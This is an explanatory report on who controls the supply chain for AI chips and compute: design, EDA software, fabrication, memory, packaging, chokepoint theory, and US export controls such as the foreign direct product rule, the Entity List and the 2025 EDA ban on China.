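# Who controls the supply chain for AI chips and computing power: the United States, China and Europe

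## How an AI chip is made and put to work

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Manufacturers sell them in one package with their memory, and large AI systems run on thousands of them at a time. Compute is the usual word for the processing capacity they provide, whether a company owns or rents it.

No country makes AI chips alone. US companies design most of them and write most of the software used to design them. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the machines for making them. China has since invested heavily in its own chips and data centres. European governments, especially the Dutch, have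 had to decide which machines their companies may sell. Much of the debate over the supply chain is about chokepoints, which are steps that have few suppliers and no quick substitute, and that a government can cut off.

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example to follow through the whole sequence. It began shipping in 2022, and analysts still compare other chips to it.

### From design file to silicon

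Nvidia, a Californian company, designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its architects decide how many arithmetic units a chip has, how much memory it carries and how data travel between the two. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres. Cloud companies often hire a design house for this work, such as Broadcom or Marvell in the United States or Alchip in Taiwan. The design house holds the software licences and takes the design to the factory for the client.

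Most chip designers license ready-made designs for some parts of a chip, such as a processor core or the circuit that exchanges data with memory, from companies like Arm in Britain and Rambus in the United States. Nvidia's Grace, the general-purpose processor that works alongside its newer AI chips, uses Arm's architecture.

Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code, then depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software for the rest of the design. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) describes the steps. A synthesis program translates the code into small standard circuits that suit the factory's process. Another program places these circuits and routes billions of wires between them, which takes two to three months and dozens of attempts. Further programs check timing and power, and the last ones check the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules, which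 number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. Checking takes up about 65% of design time in total. An error that remains in the manufactured chip costs $50–100 million to fix for the most advanced chips and delays the product by six to twelve months. After one to two years, the designer sends the finished layout file to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the H100. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon 300 millimetres across. The largest wafer suppliers, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, are Japanese. Japan is also home to JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, two of the main makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating needed to print circuits.

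The circuit then grows layer by layer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and a coat of photoresist goes on top. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating, using extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns. A developing liquid washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film left uncovered. This cycle repeats dozens of times. ASML, a Dutch company, makes almost all of the advanced lithography machines, as Blablová and Rahman (2025) note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of deposition and etching machines.

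A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate pieces of silicon called dies. A die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, and the H100's measures 814. Roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and defects will ruin some of them.

TSMC had 75% of the world foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. That market includes cheap chips for cars and appliances, so the figure is not TSMC's share of AI chips. TSMC's share also depends on which companies count as foundries. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis from the market research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44% for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture their own chip designs.

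### Memory, packaging and the data centre

The logic die, which does the arithmetic, needs a very fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides it from stacks of ordinary memory dies beside the processor, up to 16 high in the newest generations. The H100 has five such stacks, with 80 gigabytes in all. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron divide the market, but their shares change quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows SK Hynix falling from 64% to 50% within a year while Samsung more than doubles its share to 33%.

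Packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks into one device. They sit on an interposer, usually a flat piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of tiny connections. TSMC also does this work, under the name CoWoS. According to Zeng, TSMC is targeting a capacity of 125,000 wafers a month for CoWoS, compared with 165,000 for 3-nanometre manufacturing. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States also package chips. Packages have been growing, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the H100's successor, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory. People in the industry call both a die and a finished package a "chip", but an AI chip is the package.

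Server makers then mount the packages on boards and add power supplies, cooling, network equipment and general-purpose processors. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, and Dell and Supermicro in the United States sell servers under their own names. Buyers could get Nvidia's H100 in servers of four or eight chips, while Blackwell comes in liquid-cooled racks of 72. Nvidia says in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that its supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

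Racks connected by a fast network form a cluster, which can work on a single job. Nvidia says hundreds of thousands of chips can act as one computer this way. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's share to its own chips, the TPUs. The owners run their own models on part of this capacity, and most rent out the rest. The cloud customer at the end of the chain may be an AI developer that rents a whole cluster for months, or an office that pays for a model's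 answers without knowing which chip computed them.

In order of production, the steps and their leading firms are these:

| Step | Leading firms | Home countries | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States; China (Huawei) | Nvidia 70–75%, a projection in Patel and Singh |
| Licensed design blocks | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus | Britain, United States | – |
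| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Germany (Siemens) | Over 85% together: Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | – |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Almost all advanced machines: Blablová and Rahman |
| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | – |
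| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 75%, 6% and 5% in Q3 2026: Counterpoint Research |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% in Q2 2026: Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | – |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States | – |
| Clusters and cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute in Q4 2025: Epoch AI |

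### Training, and why it takes thousands of chips

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a cluster sets these weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text (a word or a piece of one), two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. One H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 200 years to train the model, and ten thousand would need about a week if none of them ever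 had to wait for another.

In practice, a chip's arithmetic units spend a good deal of time waiting for data. Llama 3's weights fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than one H100 can hold, and training requires storing several more numbers for each weight. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, give each group of chips a different portion of the text, and have all the chips exchange results at every round of corrections. Epoch AI estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale arithmetic units sit idle while data travel between chips. In a current 72-chip Nvidia rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips in the rack but only 100 to chips in other racks, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

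### Prefill, decode and memory bandwidth

Data can run short inside a single chip too. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between the memory and the arithmetic units, and for the H100 Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes a second. Computer architects relate the two limits in what they call the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. For the H100, *P* divided by *B* is about 295 operations per byte. A program that does fewer than that leaves arithmetic units idle, so adding more units would not make it faster.

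Inference has two phases, one on each side of that line. In the first, prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches for all of them. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens. A 1,000-token prompt therefore needs about 1,000 operations per byte, well above 295, and the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. For this reason, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training.

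In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip reads every weight for each token and performs only two operations with it. That is one operation per byte read, about a three-hundredth of what the H100 could do. Two H100s sharing Llama 3 take 21 milliseconds to read its 140 gigabytes of weights, so they can write at most about 48 tokens a second for that user, however fast their arithmetic.

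Operators partly avoid this by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip can use each weight for several users every time it reads it from memory. Batching only helps up to a point, because each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must reread for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that at 128,000 tokens, the cache for a model of Llama 3's size reaches 43 gigabytes per conversation.

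The difference between the phases depends on prompt length and batch size. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that very short prompts (64 tokens, say) and very long ones make prefill more dependent on memory bandwidth, while large batches make decode more dependent on arithmetic speed. But the difference is usually large. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Hardware development has not closed the gap. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

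### Units for counting compute

AI chips differ so much that counting them reveals little about computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) in its rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on a common scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

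Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but according to a footnote in its data sheet, this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights equal to zero (Nvidia 2024). The BIS definition counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, so the TPP of an H100 is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit rate gives the same result. Under the 2025 text of the rule, a TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the strictest category. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that category if its performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of logic die, is 5.92 or more.

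An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's processing performance as a number of H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. That calculation uses TPP, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit operations alone. The two methods mostly agree, but they differ on chips with especially fast 4-bit arithmetic, because TPP uses whichever format scores highest. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000 and makes it equal to 3.4 H100s, but by its 16-bit rate it would equal 2.5. For decode, where memory bandwidth matters most, its 8 terabytes a second make it equal to about 2.4.

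## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Controlling a step in a supply chain means being able to deny others access to it and withstand the consequences. An export ban takes sales away from a country's own companies and may provoke retaliation, so its government may be unable to keep the ban in place.

A large market share, a technical lead or ownership can be a misleading guide to who controls a supply chain. In 2020 TSMC had over half of the world foundry market and the best manufacturing technology, and Huawei was its second-largest customer. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September because BIS had extended US export law to chips made for Huawei with American machines or software. The US government was able to cut off this supply even though it owned no part of TSMC and no American factory could match TSMC's.

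Ownership gave the Chinese company Wingtech just as little control over Nexperia, its Dutch maker of simple chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, and days later a Dutch court suspended the firm's Chinese chief executive. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China, and European carmakers ran short of chips. Wingtech owned Nexperia throughout, but each government could give orders to the part of the company on its own territory.

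### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) presents the best-known theory of this kind of power. It describes the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are companies, banks or cables, linked by the dealings between them. The paper argues that these networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to nodes that already have many connections, many services become more useful as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. Businesses build these hubs because they are efficient, and governments later find other uses for them.

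Hubs give governments two kinds of advantage. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate, is the ability to collect the information that passes through a hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalise others' use of it. To gain either advantage, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using it.

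SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between about 11,000 financial institutions, has given the United States and its allies both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The US Treasury searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The internet gave the United States only the panopticon effect. American intelligence agencies copied much foreign traffic, but Farrell and Newman point out that no US institution could make internet companies cut other countries off.

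Their theory differs from two older accounts of economic power. In one, a country with many rich consumers can demand concessions for access to its market. In the other, power comes from dependence between pairs of countries, such as a buyer of gas and its supplier. A country in a bad bilateral relationship can look for another partner, but a bank that loses access to the only worldwide messaging system has no comparable alternative.

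The theory fits AI chips fairly well. BIS learns from US export licence applications who wants a product and what for, and it can stop a sale by refusing the licence. But SWIFT is valuable to each bank because other banks use it, whereas an etching machine works equally well if nobody else owns one. Concentration in chipmaking has more to do with development costs and experience that competitors lack. A map of who trades with whom will not show how long such an advantage will last. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains*, a case study of the US controls on Huawei, makes this criticism after examining design software and chipmaking machines. It recommends analysing how firms divide the work along the value chain.

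### Why targets build replacements

The most serious objection to using a chokepoint is that doing so gives everyone who depends on it a reason to replace it. Farrell and Newman raise this objection themselves. In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, from its American suppliers, which appears to have prompted the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that governments that overuse a hub may lose it. He also expects technologies that need very large fixed investments to be harder to displace, which would favour whoever holds the chokepoints in chipmaking.

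*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) puts the objection into a mathematical model. A dominant country threatens to withhold an input unless other countries do what it wants. They anticipate this and subsidise domestic alternatives, even though these are less efficient. In the simplest version of the model, every other country stops buying from the dominant supplier completely. The dominant country does better if it can commit in advance to demanding less, because its customers then have less reason to leave.

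China's restriction of rare earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan, is the usual historical test of whether a dominant supplier can coerce its customers. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China then produced 97% of the world's supply, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014). Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, found that markets adjusted in ways that kept the cost to Japan low, even though China's share should have been close to ideal for coercion. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, an economic study of the same restrictions, finds that they prompted innovation in foreign industries that used rare earths, and that such responses can be strong enough to leave those industries better off.

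However, the episode is weaker evidence than it seems, because fifteen years later China still dominated the supply, and its 2025 mineral controls put real pressure on Washington. Buyers have an immediate incentive to replace a supplier, but doing so may take decades or never happen.

Drezner also complains that commentators have stretched the idea until "anything and everything has been weaponized", and that coercion often hurts its targets without changing what they do, as with US financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela. The second complaint matters less for AI chips, because Washington mainly wants China to have less computing power, and refusing a sale can help with that even if Beijing concedes nothing.

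### Three tests

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on how few alternative suppliers there are, how long it would take to switch to a substitute, and how much legal control governments have over it. A supplier can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

**Concentration.** Power over buyers rises steeply as a country's share of supply nears 100%. Suppose a country controls a share *s* of the foreign supply of some input and withholds it. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the effective price of the foreign input to the buyer is then multiplied by

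(1 / (1 − *s*)) ^ (1 / (*σ* − 1))

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign supplier for another. At *σ* = 6, the value that the three economists use for goods, losing half of the supply raises the price by 15%. Losing 85% raises it by 46%, and losing 95% by 82%. If substitution is harder, with *σ* at 2, the last two cases become a 6.7-fold and a 20-fold increase. A rival with a tenth of the market can therefore be worth far more to the target than its size suggests.

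The formula is a rough guide, because the economists apply it to broad sectors such as finance and manufacturing, and it assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. In the formula, suppliers that answer to the same government, or to governments that act together, count as one, because the target cannot escape a ban by switching between them. The relevant share for deposition and etching machines is therefore the combined share of the United States, Japan and any other country that joins the ban.

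How long it takes to replace a supplier helps determine whether it is a chokepoint. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists factors that market share leaves out: switching costs, inventories, the time needed to build new capacity, and qualification periods. Qualification is the testing a factory does before using a new machine or chemical in production. It is slow because a tiny impurity or misalignment can lower the yield, the share of dies that work.

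Stockpiles give the target of a cutoff time to find a substitute. If a factory needs three years to find one and has one year's worth of spare parts, the shortage lasts about two years. If the parts last longer than the search, there is no shortage. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a theoretical study of how shocks spread between industries, notes that the effects of sanctions in the short run and the long run "can differ dramatically" for this reason. An estimate of a chokepoint's strength is therefore of little use unless it specifies a date.

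**Legal reach.** A government can most easily control a supplier on its own territory. Otherwise, it can claim jurisdiction over foreign goods, as the United States did with TSMC, or put pressure on a government that has jurisdiction. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML as an example. To keep advanced lithography machines out of China, the United States could press the company directly or press the Dutch government to restrict its exports.

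They find advantages in pressuring either firms or their government. A firm deciding whether to give in considers only its own loss and ignores how its retreat weakens other firms, so a powerful country can play firms off against one another. A government takes those effects into account, so it is harder to push. But Washington can threaten one of a country's industries to make its government act on another, which helps if the company Washington cares about does not depend much on American goods.

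### Foxconn and Zeiss

Foxconn, the Taiwanese server maker, said it had about 40% of the AI server market in 2024. But Quanta and Wistron also build servers around Nvidia's chips, and big customers divide their orders among several manufacturers. If Foxconn stopped deliveries, its customers would probably have a few bad quarters while its competitors added production lines and test equipment. They would then buy from those competitors, and Foxconn might never get the orders back. Taiwan's government could order Foxconn to stop, but that would delay customers only briefly and do lasting harm to Taiwan's own industry.

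A single Taiwanese server maker can be easy to replace, but buyers would struggle if Taiwan ordered all of its server makers to stop together, because alternatives such as Quanta and Wistron are Taiwanese too.

Carl Zeiss SMT, a German optics company, is much smaller than ASML but harder to replace. ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, as Pham and Scholten (2026) note in *The Chain of Peace*, and Zeiss is its only source of the mirrors inside them. The machines need mirrors because glass lenses absorb extreme ultraviolet light. The mirrors' surfaces must match the ideal shape to within a fraction of a nanometre. The two companies worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. A newcomer would have to develop both the mirrors and the instruments for measuring them.

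Zeiss passes the tests of concentration and time, and Germany has legal authority over its exports. The difficulty is cost, because a German ban on deliveries to ASML would also do great damage to Zeiss SMT. ASML is by far Zeiss SMT's most important customer and owns 24.9% of it. Germany could more plausibly use its position to influence where the finished machines go.

### How US law covers goods made abroad

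The United States claims more authority over foreign products than any other country does. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country, as long as the item is subject to US jurisdiction. That jurisdiction covers anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is, and two rules extend it to foreign-made goods.

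The de minimis rule places a foreign product under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set percentage of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards it, so ordinary American screws and cables do not. BIS has removed the threshold for some sensitive products, so a single American component can be enough to bring them under US jurisdiction.

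Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction even if it contains nothing American. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS used this rule to stop TSMC's sales to Huawei. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain products and certain destinations or buyers, because without such limits it would cover a large part of the world's electronics.

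Exporting an item under US jurisdiction may require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), depending on the product, the country, the use and the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people for whom exporters need a licence, in most cases for every item under US jurisdiction, including goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2020.

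Each entry also has its own licence review policy, so two companies on the same list can face very different restrictions. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it considers each sale individually. SMIC's original entry applied a presumption of denial to items needed only for chips of 10 nanometres or below, and case-by-case review to the rest.

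### A machine sold to a listed factory

Suppose a South Korean company sells an older type of etching machine for $5 million to a Chinese chip factory, or fab, on the Entity List. The machine has $900,000 worth of American parts, but only $600,000 worth are controlled for export to China. The controlled share is 12% of the price, below the 25% threshold, so the de minimis rule does not place the machine under US export controls.

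The seller next has to check the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 BIS added a version for companies with "footnote 5" beside their names on the Entity List. It covers most kinds of chipmaking machine, and applies to any that contains even one chip from a factory that relies on American equipment. Nearly all chip factories do, and every modern etching machine has chips in its controls. If the buyer has the footnote, the seller needs a US licence and should expect a refusal. Otherwise, the seller can export this machine without a US licence.

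The country of manufacture also matters. In the December 2024 version, BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. If the same machine came from a Dutch factory, the Dutch government would decide, unless the machine's controlled American parts were worth more than $1.25 million.

| Built in | Controlled US content | Buyer on the Entity List | US licence needed? |
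|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 12% | Without footnote 5 | No |
| South Korea | 12% | With footnote 5 | Yes, under the foreign direct product rule |
| Netherlands | 12% | With footnote 5 | No |
| Netherlands | 30% | With or without footnote 5 | Yes, under the de minimis rule |

More advanced machines face stricter rules, which cover sales to any fab in China. Separate restrictions stop US citizens from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips, even with equipment that is otherwise outside US jurisdiction. A seller can therefore be unable to use its American engineers to service a machine, even if the machine itself needs no licence. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, addresses the gaps between American and allied controls.

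### The Affiliates Rule

For years the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity could generally keep buying. A listed company could set up a new firm faster than BIS could list it.

BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. According to *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed entities. The rule combines listed entities' stakes, so it would cover a fab owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a fab, the rule covers both companies, although the listed company's economic interest in the fab is only 30%.

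The Affiliates Rule moved much of the work from BIS to exporters, who now had to identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. It also sharply escalated the trade dispute with China. Within two weeks, Beijing announced new mineral controls that also applied outside its borders and included a rule for affiliates. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

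BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. The number of applications is a poor measure of the trade at stake, because a seller who expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying.

Under the suspension order, the Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which BIS published on 9 November, suspends the rule until the same date. China extended some of its own suspensions by two months, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma (2026) in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. The Affiliates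 Rule was still suspended in early December 2026.

The United States had the same jurisdiction in November 2025 as in September, but using it now risked retaliation from China, which could deny the United States things it needed. Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), had already described a US–China deal in June 2025 as the point at which Washington began to see others "do unto it as it has eagerly done unto others".

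BIS still uses ownership as a test. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips applies to data centres that provide significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, ten days after BIS postponed the Affiliates Rule again.

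## Chip design, design software and programming tools

American companies lead in AI chip design, in electronic design automation (EDA) software and in the programming software that developers use to run AI models on the chips. These three leads give Washington very different amounts of control. China has capable chip designers but still depends heavily on American EDA software, which the US government cut off for several weeks in 2025. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is free to download, and developers stay with it because of the work involved in switching.

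### Who can design an AI chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom design the fastest AI chips, but knowledge of how to design them is fairly widespread. Google began using its first TPU in its data centres in 2015, about 15 months after the project began. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, when TSMC still manufactured its chips. The Ascend 910 could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice as many as Nvidia's V100, although the V100 was two years older and was made with a less advanced process. Nvidia retook the lead in 2020 with the A100, which could perform 312 trillion. Huawei lost access to TSMC that year and fell much further behind.

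It is hard to say how much of today's gap comes from design. Nvidia's B300 performs about 4.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the B300's two dies are each close to the maximum of 850. The B300's larger area therefore accounts for a factor of about two. Denser transistors, higher power, faster clocks and better architecture account for roughly another factor of two. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei chose small dies because SMIC, its foundry, would lose too many large ones to defects, and better architects could not prevent those losses.

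Washington can hold back Nvidia's chips, but it cannot withhold the ability to design one.

### Arm and RISC-V

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out. A program compiled for one instruction set will not run on a processor with another. Arm licenses both its instruction set and ready-made cores that use it. Arm matters more for the general-purpose processors that work beside AI chips than for the chips' arithmetic units, for which Nvidia and Huawei have their own instruction sets. Some AI chips also contain small Arm-compatible cores for control tasks. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report finding such cores in Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

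Arm suspended its work with Huawei in May 2019, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Arm resumed licensing that autumn, after concluding that the relevant versions of its architecture were of British origin. But Britain has export controls too. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's fastest server cores because Arm expected the British and American governments to refuse a licence. Such a ban takes effect slowly, since a company that already holds an architecture licence, as Huawei does, can continue to design its own cores.

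RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone can use without paying or asking permission. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010, and the organisation that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. US export law generally does not restrict published technology, so access to RISC-V would be difficult to cut off, although some members of Congress have asked for limits on American cooperation with China on it. Alibaba designs RISC-V cores, and Nvidia uses small ones as controllers inside its own chips. RISC-V removes the need for a licence from Arm, but a company that adopts it still needs EDA software to design a processor.

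### How a design kit ties software to a factory

A foundry gives its customers a process design kit for each manufacturing process. The kit contains electrical models of the transistors, the rules a layout must meet and, usually, a library of small standard circuits with their sizes, speeds and power consumption. EDA programs use these files throughout the design process. For example, to check whether a signal will arrive in time, a program adds up the delays the kit lists for each circuit and wire along the signal's path.

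A layout for TSMC's 5-nanometre process cannot be used to make chips at SMIC. The two companies' standard circuits have different dimensions, their wires have different resistance, and a shape that TSMC can print may fail on SMIC's machines. A designer who changes foundry can keep the code that describes the chip's behaviour, but has to repeat synthesis, placement, routing and most of the checking.

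The kits also favour established software companies. Foundries and EDA companies spend years adapting the kit and the programs to each other before a new process enters production, and the foundry then certifies particular programs for it. A newcomer needs the foundry's confidential data and enough test chips to prove that its simulations match real silicon. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA get both early. Together they have more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Their worldwide share is not much higher.

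### The cut-off of May to July 2025

BIS used this position in May 2025 by writing directly to the three companies instead of publishing a rule. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), as was Siemens's (Ma and Zhong, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*, 2025), and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). According to Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence's letter required a licence for EDA software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Most Chinese customers had previously been able to buy this software without a licence.

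Siemens is German, but it got most of its EDA business by buying Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company, in 2017. Much of the development still takes place in the United States, so German ownership did not protect Siemens's Chinese customers from US export law.

The ban was also expensive for the sellers. China had provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's the year before, and Synopsys suspended its financial forecast, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters. Tom's Hardware describes the withdrawal as part of an exchange for Chinese rare earths. The research firm Trivium China (2025) had judged that the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because a lasting one would be so disruptive.

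The episode leaves little doubt about Washington's legal reach, since three letters were enough to stop the main suppliers. It is much weaker evidence of how badly a ban would hurt China. Customers typically license EDA software for about three years, longer than it takes to design an advanced chip, so many design teams could keep using their installed software without updates or support. A ban lasting several years would do more harm, because new processes need new design kits and new versions of the programs. But Washington gave up this ban within six weeks to get something it needed from Beijing. In October 2025 Donald Trump threatened export controls on all critical software, then dropped that threat too after the Busan truce.

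A narrower restriction remained in force. Since 2022 BIS has required licences for software to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC first used in its 2-nanometre process. The rule has little immediate effect on chips designed for production at SMIC, which cannot yet manufacture these transistors.

### What Chinese design tools can do

Empyrean, in Beijing, is China's best-known EDA company. It sells complete sets of programs for designing analogue circuits and display panels, but in 2025 it still lacked some of the programs for large digital chips, the kind that AI needs. Other Chinese EDA companies mostly sell programs for single design steps. BIS added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024, which makes it harder for the company to work with foreign foundries on their newest processes. When the 2025 ban ended, Tom's Hardware judged the American and German products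 "by far more versatile" than Chinese ones.

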